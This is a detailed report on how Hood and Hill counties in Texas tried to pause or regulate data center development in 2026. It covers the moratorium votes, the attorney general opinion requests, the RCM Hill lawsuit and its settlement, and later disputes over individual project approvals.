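### The debate on 24 February

Andrews gave a long speech against the pause and cited several court cases. He argued that the county code gave "no expressed authority for a moratorium," according to FOX 4's *Hood County once again rejects moratorium on data centers* (2026). He wanted to use Subchapter K to write rules that would keep out data centers that need a lot of water, and the commissioners planned to take up regulations on 10 March. Andrews also offered to go to Austin with the residents and march for a change in state law. People in the audience called back, "Where were you?" Some of them had recently attended a rally in Austin.

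Representative David Cook came to argue for a pause and proposed more than the draft order contained. Texas Scorecard reported that he urged the commissioners to withdraw their conditional approvals, draft development standards and appoint a committee to carry them out, all as part of a four-month moratorium. He was running for state senate, and the Republican primary was a week away.

Withdrawing the approvals was the most ambitious and riskiest part of Cook's plan. The draft order would have let already accepted concept plans go forward, so only his version threatened Comanche Circle directly. Because of vested rights, the county would have needed grounds under its old rules to revoke an approval. Sailfish had until 27 February to supply the information the county had requested, so on 24 February the county could not yet cite a missed deadline. When the commissioners revoked Pacifico's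 approval in March, the company sued.

County Judge Ron Massingill again worried about the cost of a lawsuit. He said anyone who wanted to spend a lot of money should "get a litigation going on." Eagle wanted a judge to settle the question and replied, "This needs to get down to the courthouse."

Their exchange shows why the county's legal position stayed unclear. A court ruling would bind the parties, but the most likely way to get one was to adopt a pause and wait for a developer or the state to sue. An attorney general's opinion would cost the county much less but would only be advice. The majority voted no and so avoided a lawsuit that could have produced a binding ruling.

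Massingill also thought that some of the projects might fail on their own. He did not expect Sailfish to be "around in a year and a half," because investors might not fund a demanding project and the technology could soon be out of date. His doubts were reasonable, since Sailfish had never built a data center, but counting on its failure was a gamble because another company might then buy the site and take over the project.

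Dozens of residents spoke, many of them for the moratorium. Molly Tanner, 14, said her family would have to move if the data centers were built. Therese Schmidt, who is raising a young son, told FOX 4 it was frustrating to have "absolutely no choice in what's put next door." Brian Glynn, who feared for his and his wife's lungs, walked out before the vote. After the vote, many in the audience chanted "resign, resign."

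Andrews, Wilson and Massingill voted no, and Eagle and Samuelson voted yes. The new support for a pause was mostly political, while Andrews and Massingill based their objections on the law and the cost of a lawsuit. Slawson and Cook answered the legal objection, but neither could promise that the county would win in court or offer to pay the county's lawyers.

### The resolution asking for a special session

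The five members then agreed on a resolution. Hood County Commissioners' Court's *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (2026) declares "strong opposition" to additional data centers anywhere in Texas until the state has enforceable safeguards for the electrical grid, water and public health. Most of its language comes from a resolution that the State Republican Executive Committee adopted unanimously on 7 February, three days before the first Hood County vote. Texas Scorecard described the party's resolution as opposing data centers that evaporate large amounts of water for cooling, but the county's resolution is not limited to those data centers.

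The resolution asked Abbott to call a special session at which the legislature would:

1. require developers to disclose the electricity and water each project would need, before final approval
2. bar approval of any project without an independent study of its effects on the state grid and regional water supplies
3. make state agencies set standards for data centers, such as efficient cooling or the use of reclaimed water
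4. give counties, cities and other local bodies a way to "participate meaningfully in land and resource use decisions"

The disclosure rule would have addressed the lack of power-use estimates in most of the concept plans before the commissioners. The request about local decisions was much vaguer. Massingill had said at the meeting that he wanted the legislature to let counties adopt moratoriums, but the resolution did not include that request. A right to "participate" could mean little more than a chance to comment.

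The three members who had just refused to pause data centers in their own county supported the resolution opposing new ones across the state. It had no legal force, so nobody could sue the county for blocking a project, and it matched their view that the state had to act first. The county addressed copies to Abbott, the lieutenant governor, four state lawmakers and several agencies. Slawson was on the list, but Senator Paul Bettencourt and Representative Jared Patterson, who had written to the attorney general against county moratoriums, were not.

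Eagle asked Cook how likely a special session was. "Until he makes a call, it's not happening," Cook said of Governor Abbott. Abbott had evidently not called one by 19 August, when Public Citizen (2026) was still asking for one in testimony to a House committee. That day Hunt and McAfee (2026) reported in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* that efforts to regulate the industry had made little progress because state leaders were divided.

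On 21 September, Governor Abbott widened an existing state moratorium on data center approvals to include environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). This was close to what the Hood County majority had said the county could not do. But his action applied to approvals that the state controls, so it is not evidence that a county can suspend its own.

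### Hood County's two questions

KERA reported that the commissioners agreed at the meeting to seek an attorney general's opinion instead of adopting a pause. Mills had already written to Attorney General Ken Paxton on 23 February, so the request was not a result of the vote, although the commissioners may have endorsed it afterward. According to Texas Scorecard, he asked:

- whether Subchapter K allows Hood County to impose a moratorium
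- if so, for how long

The attorney general's office numbered the request RQ-0633-KP. The Texas Association of Counties summarizes the question as whether the county may declare a moratorium "on industrial development." A favorable answer could therefore help the county pause factories and mines as well as data centers.

The question about length will matter only if the attorney general finds that the county has the power to impose a pause. Subchapter K sets no time limit for a pause, and the limits in House Bill 2559 apply only to cities. The attorney general might say that a pause can last as long as the county reasonably needs to write new rules. But how long Hood County needs is partly a factual question, and the Texas Attorney General's *About Attorney General Opinions* explains that opinions cannot settle factual disputes. The county would probably get a general standard instead of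 a number of days, and a developer could still argue in court that six months was too long.

An attorney general's opinion interprets existing law and cannot add to it. If Subchapter K does not allow a moratorium, the danger to the watershed and the strength of public feeling would not change the answer.

The Texas Attorney General's office asks for legal briefs from groups an opinion is likely to affect and welcomes comments from the public, according to a 2004 column by the attorney general. In the Franklin County solar case, the Public Utility Commission and a county commissioner both sent briefs. News reports have not mentioned any brief on Hood County's request, so it is unclear whether the data center companies or the residents' groups have submitted arguments to the office.

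### Delta County's seven questions

The Delta County attorney's request, RQ-0634-KP, is dated one day after Mills's. Both are about moratoriums, but Delta County asked about the powers of counties in general.

| | Hood County (RQ-0633-KP) | Delta County (RQ-0634-KP) |
|---|---|---|
| Counties covered | Hood County only | Counties in general |
| Possible source of the power | Subchapter K | Any statute or the state constitution |
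| Kind of power | Whether the law "allows" a moratorium, in Texas Scorecard's summary | "Express, direct and specifically granted" authority |
| Projects | Industrial development | Solar, wind, battery and other clean energy projects, and data centers |
| Length | How long a moratorium could last | Temporary, conditional or indefinite moratoriums |

The attorney general could read every statute the same way and still answer the two requests differently, because their wording differs on the kind of power involved. According to the Texas Association of Counties' summary, the Delta County request covers only express authority. No Texas statute is known to give counties an express power to pause data centers, so the likely answer to that request is no. Mills's question, as reported, could also cover an implied power, which is the basis of Hood County's best argument.

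Delta County asked about moratoriums on building and operating projects as well as on permits. A moratorium on building or operating projects, like Franklin County's, would be harder to defend than Hood County's draft order, which restricted only the county's own handling of applications.

The attorney general could tell Delta County that ordinary counties cannot adopt moratoriums and still tell Hood County that Subchapter K allows it to adopt one. The opposite result seems very unlikely, because if counties in general could adopt moratoriums, Hood County could too, unless the attorney general decided that Subchapter K's own procedures precluded one.

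Lee noted that an opinion for Hood County might not apply statewide. A favorable opinion is less likely to apply elsewhere than an unfavorable one, because other counties could not use a power that came from Subchapter K. If the attorney general found that even Hood County could not pause development, a county with only the ordinary road and subdivision powers would have a hard time arguing that it could.

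### No known answer

State law, reproduced in the Texas Attorney General's *Legal Authority to Issue Opinions*, gives the attorney general 180 days after receiving a request to issue an opinion. The office can take longer, or decline to answer, if it tells the requester why in writing before the deadline. If it received the two requests on the dates they were written, the answers were due around 22 August for Hood County and 23 August for Delta County.

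The office sometimes uses nearly all of that time, and it took 176 days to answer Franklin County. But it can move faster. By 27 March it had answered RQ-0632-KP, the request numbered just before Hood County's, which concerned poll watchers and election inspectors.

No opinion on either moratorium request is known, but the latest direct evidence dates from before the deadlines. Love reported on 11 August that Hood County's request was unanswered, and The Fayette County Record had reported the same of Delta County's around the start of June. The latest official notice found is *Requests for Opinions* (2026), dated 14 August, in the Texas Register, the state's journal of official notices. It lists a new request from Cooke County but no answer to either earlier request. There is also no public record of a letter telling Mills that his answer would be late.

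If the requests are still open, a new attorney general will probably inherit them. A request can stay open through a change of attorney general, as Franklin County's did in 2023, when a provisional Texas Attorney General answered it. Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026), in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*, reported on 4 December that Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson planned to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and might not continue some of the more controversial ones. The report was about lawsuits and doesn't indicate how Johnson would interpret Subchapter K.

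The change could also affect the threat of a state lawsuit that worried the commissioners in February. Johnson would decide whether the state sued a county that adopted a moratorium after he took office, though developers could still sue.

An opinion in Hood County's favor would now come too late to stop the concept plans for Comanche Circle and Amazon's Project Spectrum, because the commissioners approved both before the August deadline. It could still help the county defend a pause on projects whose developers have not yet filed.

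## Hill County, which passed a pause and withdrew it after a lawsuit

Hill County's experience is the closest evidence of what might have happened if Hood County had passed its moratorium. Hill County's commissioners court adopted a one-year moratorium on 12 May 2026. A developer sued on 27 May, and the commissioners withdrew the measure on 4 June. The pause lasted 23 days, longer than the two weeks Goldenstein reported.

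### The vote of 12 May

Hill County is rural and lies about 55 miles south of Fort Worth. County Judge Shane Brassell knew of at least eight planned data centers, mostly because he had heard about farmers selling their land, The Texas Tribune reported. Developers did not have to tell the county about their plans. Many came forward only after the moratorium appeared on the agenda, when they called to oppose it.

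The commissioners heard nearly four hours of public comment, much of it about water and fire risks in areas that only volunteer fire departments serve. Commissioner Jim Holcomb, who had proposed the pause, and Commissioner Larry Crumpton voted for it. Commissioners Scotty Hawkins and Martin Lake voted against it, and Brassell broke the tie in its favor. Hawkins wanted to keep data centers out but thought the moratorium was illegal, according to Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026), a local news report.

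The order halted new data centers of more than 1,000 square feet, large battery storage sites, power generation projects and related infrastructure in the unincorporated area. It could last up to 12 months, but would end sooner if the commissioners adopted new infrastructure and safety standards. Existing projects were exempt, so the company Nexus could keep building a data center on a 2,000-acre site near Hubbard.

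The stated purpose was to study the effects on roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency response. Holcomb called the pause a matter of public health and safety and said it was not meant to impair anyone's property rights.

County Attorney David Holmes told the commissioners that they lacked the authority to adopt the order. He considered the attorney general's opinion on Franklin County's solar moratorium "very analogous" and cited Senator Paul Bettencourt's letter about Hood County. He also pointed out that even cities could not pause development for a full year. Holmes expected developers, and perhaps the attorney general, to sue quickly.

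Brassell and Holcomb seem to have agreed with much of this advice. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the developer's filing in the later lawsuit, Brassell called the moratorium "illegal" at the meeting and Holcomb said it was "against the law." The company had an obvious interest in quoting those remarks, but Brassell's other public statements are consistent with them. Lee's *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban* (2026) reports that he told E&E News his constituents were begging for help and said, "I have no other mechanism but this." He also called the vote a "shot across the bow" to make the state regulate data centers or let counties do it. The moratorium was partly a protest, which helps explain why the commissioners passed it despite their lawyer's advice.

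### The response from the state and from Robert Paterson

In February, Bettencourt had asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that passed a moratorium, which now included Hill County. No state lawsuit against the county is known. Governor Greg Abbott's office declined to comment on the vote, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Brassell said state legislators had told him that they were concerned about private property rights and that both Abbott and President Donald Trump wanted more data centers.

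Robert Paterson, the land use professor who thought the pause was on "good grounds," also described counties as "pretty well hamstrung," according to Lee. He may have meant that the pause was reasonable but that counties have few powers to defend even a reasonable measure. The lawsuit that followed could have become the test case he thought Texas needed.

### RCM Hill's lawsuit

RCM Hill, a Texas company that prepares sites for data centers, demanded on 13 May that the county withdraw the moratorium by 20 May. The county did not, and on 27 May the company sued in federal district court in Waco. It named the county, Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton as defendants, but not the two commissioners who had voted no. One of its claims sought damages from the three officials personally. RCM Hill conceded that legislative immunity might protect them from liability for their votes, but the claim still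 gave them a personal reason to worry.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, RCM Hill signed contracts with four landowners to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million, where it planned to build a 1,235-megawatt data center called Project Aquila. The price averaged about $100,000 an acre, while the county appraisal district valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre. RCM Hill argued that only a data center could justify the price, and that without one its contracts were worth less than nothing.

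The company also had a letter from Brassell confirming that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit. The company said it had relied on the letter when choosing the site.

RCM Hill made several claims:

- The commissioners had acted ultra vires, because no statute gave them the power to adopt a moratorium.
- The moratorium took the company's property without compensation, in violation of the U.S. and Texas constitutions.
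- The county had denied the company due process by acting arbitrarily and without a fair procedure.
- The moratorium impaired existing contracts and applied new rules retroactively, which the Texas Constitution forbids.

The first claim was the strongest. RCM Hill cited *State v. Hollins*, a 2020 Texas Supreme Court decision, for the rule that an implied county power must be "indispensable" to an express one and "not simply convenient." The company also cited an older decision in which the court said judges should resolve reasonable doubts against the local government. Hill County had no obvious express power from which to imply a moratorium. Hood County has one in Subchapter K, but a moratorium there would still have to be indispensable to that power.

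The takings claim was less certain. The moratorium was due to end within a year, after which the company could have built its data center, so the land had not permanently lost its value for that use. RCM Hill replied that even a temporary taking requires compensation, and that the county would still owe it after repealing the moratorium.

### The grid deadlines and the $100 million estimate

RCM Hill said the delay was especially harmful because of a deadline for connecting to the power grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had created a one-time process called Batch Zero to study large new electricity users together and allocate capacity among them. RCM Hill learned on 12 May, the day of the county's vote, that Project Aquila was eligible.

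To stay eligible, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. Brassell's letter had allowed RCM Hill to make the second statement. The moratorium barred construction unless the county granted a waiver, and the company argued that the waiver was a new discretionary approval, which it did not have. It listed three dates:

1. By 10 July, the company had to give its attestations to the utilities that would connect the project.
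2. By 24 July, the utilities had to send them to ERCOT, and the company had to post a deposit of $61.75 million, or $50,000 per megawatt.
3. On 7 August, ERCOT would classify each project and remove any that did not qualify.

RCM Hill said in one part of its complaint that missing Batch Zero would delay the project by "a year or more," and in another that the delay would be about two years. It also said potential tenants had broken off talks and investors had lost interest in funding the deposit.

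RCM Hill estimated that the county's liability exceeded $100 million, the figure news reports gave for the lawsuit, but it asked the court to determine the compensation. The company had spent less than $1 million on the project, so nearly all of the estimate must have been the value it expected from a completed deal. A court might have considered much of that too speculative to award.

The estimate was still very large for a rural county. Hill County's General Fund took in $18.7 million and spent $10.7 million over six months, according to Lakelander's *Court hears moratorium feedback in regular session* (2026). At that rate, $100 million would cover more than four and a half years of spending. A commissioners court would find it hard to accept even a small chance of losing that much.

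Public Citizen, which had also supported the Hood County pause, called the suit a "bullying tactic" in *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*. The size of the estimate put pressure on the county, but RCM Hill also had a serious legal claim and a deadline only six weeks away.

### The withdrawal and the review checklist

On 4 June residents again urged the commissioners to keep the moratorium. After a closed session with their lawyers, all five members voted to withdraw it. Holcomb said he was voting yes to protect residents from further liability. Crumpton also cited the liability and said, "We tried," according to Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026). Neither said he had changed his mind about data centers.

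The court then adopted a checklist that local opponents of the projects had proposed. It applies to data centers, battery storage, power plants and other large developments. Before a company asks the county for a road use agreement, a tax break, a subdivision approval or any other discretionary decision, it must submit a package covering:

- who owns the project and where everything on the site will go
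- water use, wastewater and drainage
- electrical equipment and air emissions
- noise and lighting
- traffic and damage to roads
- hazardous materials and emergency plans
- economic effects

The developer must also provide technical studies and put money in escrow so the county can hire independent engineers to review the plans. The commissioners decided to add requirements on water use during construction, an evacuation plan and notice to neighbors.

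Brassell said the checklist had a firmer legal basis than the moratorium because it drew on various state statutes. That is probably true where the county already has a decision to make, such as whether to grant a tax break. But a developer who bought a single tract, needed no subdivision approval and asked for no tax break might never have to submit the package. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) notes continuing questions about whether the county had the authority to impose the new process. K&L Gates is a law firm that advises companies involved in such projects, but its doubt is reasonable, because the county needs legal authority to enforce a requirement even if it calls it a checklist.

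The county also considered adopting national fire safety standards but postponed a decision. Greg Brown, president of a local emergency services district, warned that the standards would cost more than volunteer departments could afford. He predicted five departments would close within six months. The county instead began looking at international model codes, which it could adapt to local conditions.

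### The settlement

Withdrawing the moratorium did not immediately end the lawsuit. Holmes told the commissioners on 9 June that they had hoped for a quick dismissal but RCM Hill had given no sign of dropping the case, according to Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The company dropped the suit in July under a settlement. Hill County agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County* reported. No court is known to have ruled on whether the county had the power to adopt the moratorium.

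The payment was about a thousandth of the company's estimate. The county had withdrawn the moratorium five weeks before the first grid deadline, so RCM Hill could again attest that it needed no county approval, unless the new checklist prevented this. The withdrawal probably averted most of the loss the company had predicted. If the county had kept the moratorium until August, the company would have had a much stronger claim for damages.

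Brassell said the $100,000 would come from a contingency fund and would not reduce county services. He said the suit felt like a loss "in many ways" but had revealed projects the county did not know about. He had earlier told Goldenstein that some of the less desirable developers left during the pause. If so, the moratorium had some effect even though the county never defended it in court.

Linda Pauley, a Hillsboro resident, told KXXV that Hill County could have avoided the trouble by following Van Zandt County's February moratorium. But that moratorium covered solar, wind and battery projects, so copying it would not have stopped RCM Hill's data center. Extending it to data centers would have required the same authority that Hill County lacked.

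### How the two counties compare

| | Hood County's draft order | Hill County's moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Special statute | Subchapter K, which covers all unincorporated land | None known |
| Maximum length | Six months | 12 months |
| Projects covered | Large industrial development of any kind | Data centers, large battery storage and power generation |
| What it stopped | The county's acceptance and review of applications | New construction |
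| Projects already under way | Complete applications already delivered could proceed | Existing projects were exempt, but RCM Hill's planned project was not |
| Waivers | Written steps and deadlines, with narrow grounds | Available, but RCM Hill said there were no deadlines or clear standards |
| County attorney's advice | No authority | No authority |
| Vote | Failed 3–2 | Passed 3–2 |

The most important difference between the counties is Subchapter K, which at least gave Hood County power to regulate development. Hood County could have cited that law in court, while Hill County would have had to rely on the ordinary powers that had failed to support Franklin County's solar moratorium. Hood County also had a permit system to suspend. Hill County required no building permit, so it could stop a data center only by forbidding construction directly, which was harder to justify as a pause in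 the county's own work.

Hood County's draft also gave more protection to developers who had already invested in a project. Comanche Circle's plan was on file and would have been exempt. RCM Hill had spent 16 months on Project Aquila, but Hill County had no comparable application process that could have secured it an exemption. RCM Hill based its suit on its contracts, its spending and Brassell's letter.

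A Hood County developer who had contracted to buy land but had not yet filed a plan would have been closer to RCM Hill's position. The grid deadlines could have caused a similar dispute there, because a pause adopted on 10 February could have lasted until 10 August, three days after ERCOT was due to classify the projects. But the developer's case would have been weaker in one respect, because Hood County already required permits and the developer could not have claimed that the pause created the need for county approval.

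Hood County would therefore have had a better defense than Hill County, but probably not a much lower risk of being sued. County Attorney Matthew Mills had warned mainly about the state, but in Hill County a developer sued first. The state had little time to act before Hill County's commissioners withdrew the pause, so the episode does not show that Paxton would have left Hood County alone.

### Why the withdrawal did not settle the law

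K&L Gates concluded that Hill County's quick withdrawal appeared to validate RCM Hill's premise that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. The withdrawal is weak evidence for that, because a county with a good legal argument might also have withdrawn if it risked losing several times its annual spending to defend a pause of at most a year. Holcomb and Crumpton cited the cost to explain their votes. The better evidence against the county is that its own attorney had advised before the vote that it had no authority, and that no one had identified a statute to support the moratorium.

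A lawsuit does not always force a county to back down. KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026) reported that Hood County defeated a developers' suit over the approval of two projects. But that case concerned the county's review of particular plans, and a countywide pause could have exposed the county to claims from several developers at once.

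Even a ruling against Hill County would not have settled Hood County's main question. The case was in a federal trial court, whose interpretation of Texas law does not bind Texas courts. The judge would also have had no reason to interpret Subchapter K, which does not apply in Hill County.

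## Hood County's decisions on individual projects and the lawsuits over them

The Hood County commissioners adopted permanent rules for data centers on 10 March 2026, four weeks after they first voted down the moratorium. That day they also revoked their approval of Pacifico Energy's Fort Spunky project. Over the next three months they postponed votes on two projects and approved two others, Amazon's Project Spectrum and Sailfish's Comanche Circle. Two groups of developers sued the county, and in July a judge dismissed one of the suits.

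### The rules of 10 March

All five members voted for the new rules, although they had split twice over a moratorium. County Attorney Matthew Mills, who had advised against a moratorium, was more comfortable with regulation. Texas Scorecard reported that he would not call the rules "bulletproof," but he thought they were stronger than the earlier proposal and noted that they would be permanent.

The rules cover AI data centers, cryptocurrency mines, power plants and battery storage sites. The commissioners or the county's director of development can extend them to any other large industrial user. A developer's plans must now include:

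- protection for the physical environment, particularly water quality
- evidence that the project has enough water committed to it
- a complete concept plan for all power generation, including backup power and energy storage
- certification that the project complies with the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, a 2021 state law meant to keep companies from China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and other designated countries out of critical infrastructure

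Developers must also disclose details of their energy use and drainage, according to The Texas Tribune.

The commissioners' most restrictive change was to lot coverage, the share of a property that buildings, parking lots and other structures can cover. They cut the limit from 50% to 10%. The limit applies to industrial uses, according to Govly's *Commissioner's Court March 10, 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary of the meeting. Sailfish Investors had planned to cover about 33% of the Comanche Circle site, or 46% with an additional group of buildings. Under the 10% limit, even the smaller version would need about 6,900 acres, nearly as much land as all eight of the county's proposed data centers combined.

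Subchapter K of the Texas Local Government Code expressly lets the county limit lot coverage, but a developer could argue that a 10% limit amounts to a ban on data centers. Matt Long, the development commission member who helped write the rules, told the Tribune that the point of such strict rules was to make sure "no more come in," which gives that argument some support. Long sits on an advisory body and had no vote on the rules, so his remark is only indirect evidence of what the commissioners intended.

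Developers kept filing plans after the moratorium failed. The Tribune counted four new concept plans between February and April. According to Govly, Project Red had its public hearing on 4 March, six days before the rules changed.

### Fort Spunky's loss of its water supply

Fort Spunky's concept plan named a municipal utility district as the project's primary water source. On 18 February the board of the Acton Municipal Utility District, a local public water supplier, voted unanimously not to serve the project. Commissioner Nannette Samuelson then put the plan, which the court had already approved, back on the agenda for 10 March.

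Kevin Pratt, Pacifico's chief operating officer, told the commissioners that the site had enough wells, and the company's lawyer said it was willing to develop its own utility. Doug Shaw, the groundwater district's manager, confirmed that even if state agencies approved a new utility, Pacifico would still need his board's permission to drill industrial wells.

Mills warned that rejecting the plan would put the county "on the brink of immediate litigation." After a short closed session, the commissioners rejected it 3–2. News reports do not list the individual votes. Samuelson and Commissioner Dave Eagle could have cast only two of the three votes to reject, so at least one member who had opposed the moratorium must have voted against Fort Spunky. County Judge Ron Massingill expressed reluctance and said "we're all in for litigation." His comments would fit either a reluctant vote to reject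 the plan or a vote to keep it.

Samuelson told Pratt he was welcome to resubmit the plan once he had a definite source of water. But the commissioners had adopted the 10% limit earlier in the same meeting. If the county treated a resubmitted plan as a new application, Pacifico could build on only about 86 of its 862 acres. The company could argue that its vested rights dated from its first filing.

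Pacifico sued about three weeks later, arguing that the county had no legal power to deny the project over water concerns and that the decision was "unlawful and premature." It asked the court to block the county's actions and award at least $250,000. The case was still pending in early June, and no ruling is known.

The county has a reasonable defense, because Subchapter K lets it regulate water facilities and prevent harm from inadequate ones. It could also argue that the plan it approved depended on a utility that then refused to serve the site. Pacifico can reply that the groundwater district, not the county, decides who may pump, and that a developer does not need its final water supply at the concept plan stage. The second reply became more persuasive in June, when the county accepted similar reasoning for Comanche Circle.

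### The postponed votes on Projects Red and Yellow

In late March the commissioners voted unanimously to postpone action on two data center projects because they wanted more information. KSST's *Hood County Delays Data Center Project* (2026) does not name the projects, but they were almost certainly Red and Yellow, which the commissioners twice delayed voting on. Officials disclosed at the meeting that MARA Holdings, which runs the bitcoin mine that neighbors had complained about, was connected to both projects.

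Starwood Digital Ventures presented Project Red at the hearing on 4 March, but National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital later sued over Projects Red and Yellow. MARA's role had only just become public, and the commissioners wanted the developers to be more open about their operations.

They also wanted both projects to comply with the new regulations before they would vote, the Tribune reported. This was harder to justify because the county had Project Red's plan by 4 March, so vested rights probably protected it from the new rules. The 10% limit would leave Project Red about 14 of its 139 acres for buildings and paving.

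At the same meeting, the commissioners barred the county judge from approving the Rain Lily Solar project until its developers submitted a detailed concept plan. The developers said the project was environmentally friendly and complied with the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, but the commissioners wanted the plans in writing. The county was evidently reviewing energy projects more closely, as well as data centers.

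### The approval of Amazon's Project Spectrum

Amazon disputed the commissioners' authority before they voted. On 21 May Suzan Kedron, a lawyer for the company, wrote to Mills that the county must "cease and desist" from regulating outside its powers and should let Amazon submit its site development plan. Five days later another Amazon lawyer, Jonathan Vinson, told the commissioners that the company was exempt from the county's regulations. He said it had answered their questions voluntarily, to be a good neighbor, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County OKs plans for Amazon data center*.

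In January the commissioners asked for a drainage plan, traffic assessments, an endangered species report and information on water use. On 26 May they decided that Amazon had met those conditions and approved the concept plan 3–0. Commissioner Kevin Andrews, who made the motion, said a project that met the county's rules was "not something that we get to say we don't like."

Samuelson and Eagle were absent, and news reports give no reason. Project Spectrum is in Samuelson's precinct, and several residents asked the court to wait until all its members were back. Massingill was on medical leave and said his doctor had not cleared him to return. He said he came because the court needed three members present for county employees to be paid. His attendance also allowed the court to hold the Amazon vote that day.

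The two absences probably did not change the result, because the three votes in favor were already a majority of the full court. A postponement would have given opponents more time, but the commissioners would still have needed a legal reason to reject a plan they thought met the rules.

Amazon later said that it would not build in Hood County, so the approval may have little practical effect. Its lawyers' argument could still matter, because if Subchapter K does not let the county regulate an industrial project on private land, the county has no more power than its neighbors to reject a data center.

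### Comanche Circle without conditions

Ryan Hughes, Sailfish's founder, made a similar argument in a letter to the county on 6 April, writing that it had no power to require a concept plan. On 1 June he wrote again, arguing that Sailfish had met every requirement for a concept plan and that many of the county's conditions belonged at the site development stage. Rivas Valenzuela reported that Hughes asked for approval without conditions and planned to sue if the county refused.

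The commissioners took up the request on 9 June. Dozens of residents spoke against the project, and some asked the court to deny the plan outright. One woman asked the commissioners how much they were getting paid. "Not a dime," Mills shouted back. Hughes did not attend, citing his safety, and posted sarcastic comments on the meeting's livestream.

The county's outside lawyers advised that its regulations set up a multi-step process, and that much of the engineering detail residents wanted was not due until the site development plan. Andrews and Mills also cited Hill County, which had withdrawn its moratorium five days earlier after a developer sued. Mills later said the commissioners felt that "we got to pick our battles here," according to *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026). The commissioners court approved the plan 3–1.

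| Member | Comanche Circle with conditions, 13 January | Project Spectrum, 26 May | Comanche Circle without conditions, 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Andrews | For | For | For |
| Jack Wilson | For | For | For |
| Ron Massingill | For | For | For |
| Nannette Samuelson | For | Absent | Against |
| Dave Eagle | Against | Absent | Absent |

Samuelson was the only member to change sides on Comanche Circle. News reports do not give her reasons, but her votes were consistent, since she supported conditions in January and opposed dropping them in June. Eagle, the only opponent in January, missed the June meeting for reasons that were not reported. If he had voted no again, the result would have been 3–2.

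The county had treated Fort Spunky differently three months earlier. Comanche Circle's water supply was also uncertain, because the project depended mainly on wells and Shaw had said in January that permits would take at least a year. The best reason for treating the two projects differently is that a utility had refused Fort Spunky, while no water authority had yet refused Comanche Circle. Pacifico could still use the June decision to argue that the county had held it to a stricter standard.

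By early August, the power company NRG had withdrawn its air permit application for a 2-gigawatt gas plant that would have supplied the Comanche Circle campus, according to Fort Worth Weekly, which openly sided with the opponents. NRG gave no reason. The concept plan is valid for two years, so Hughes has time to find another source of power.

### The claim that Projects Red and Yellow were approved automatically

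National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital argued in their suit that the Local Government Code gave the county 30 days to act on their development plans. The companies said that because the commissioners had missed this deadline, state law had approved the plans automatically, without a vote.

The companies also claimed that the two projects would create 60,000 jobs and increase the county's tax revenue by $3 billion. The jobs figure is hard to believe because it is close to the county's entire population, and another data center proposal there listed 220 permanent workers.

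Chapter 232 of the code, which covers dividing land into lots, sets deadlines of this kind. Hood County maintained that its review of data centers came under Chapter 231, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*.

| | Chapter 232 | Chapter 231, Subchapter K |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Regulates the subdivision of land | Lets Hood County regulate development in its unincorporated area |
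| What a developer files | A plat, or map of the proposed lots | Under the county's own rules, a concept plan and then a site development plan |
| Time limit | 30 days from a complete application | None in the statute |
| If the county misses it | The plat is approved automatically | The statute provides no automatic approval |

The dispute depended on whether a concept plan fell within the statute's definition of "development plans". That term covers preliminary plats, preliminary subdivision plans, subdivision construction plans, site plans, general plans, site development plans and land development applications. The county argued that a concept plan was none of these and that the court could not substitute another definition.

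The companies could plausibly reply that a concept plan is a general outline of a project, so it could be called a "general plan," and that a developer who submits one is applying to develop land. In January, the county's outside lawyer had also told the commissioners that they had 30 days to act on Comanche Circle's concept plan, Texas Scorecard reported. That advice does not change what the statute means, but it gives the companies' reading some support.

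### The dismissal and the appeal

District Judge Bryan Bufkin granted the county's plea to the jurisdiction, a request to dismiss a case because the court has no power to hear it, on 14 July 2026. He dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the companies cannot bring it again, KTTZ reported.

Laura Crawford, a co-founder of the residents' group Protect the Paluxy Valley, called the ruling "a big win." It helped the county, which could now take more than 30 days to review a concept plan without approving it by default. KTTZ reported that the order also reinforced the county's authority to consider a project's effects on water, infrastructure and rural character, but Texas Policy Research described the ruling as mainly about statutory interpretation and procedure. Texas Policy Research favors limited government and may prefer a narrow reading, but the reported grounds support it, because whether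 a concept plan is a "development plan" is a separate question from what the county may consider when it reviews one.

The ruling may not help the county at the next stage, when it requires a second document called a "site development plan." The definition expressly includes that term, so a developer could argue that the 30-day limit applies to this document even if it does not apply to a concept plan. The county would need a different argument from the one reported in July, and might answer that the definition covers only plans for subdividing land.

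The developers have appealed to the Second Court of Appeals in Fort Worth, according to Texas Policy Research's undated article, apparently from the summer of 2026. No decision is known. If the court reverses the dismissal, the developers could again seek a ruling that their concept plans are approved. They would still need site development plans and permits before building.

### What the case means for a moratorium

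The dismissal removes one practical obstacle to a pause because, under Bufkin's ruling, the county could hold a concept plan for more than 30 days without it being approved automatically. The county would therefore have less need to return new applications, a step the February draft order required.

But the absence of a deadline does not give the county the power to stop accepting applications. Bufkin was not asked whether Subchapter K allows a moratorium, and a trial court's ruling on that question would not bind other courts. An appellate decision would carry more weight in Hood County, but the appeal concerns the same narrow issue.

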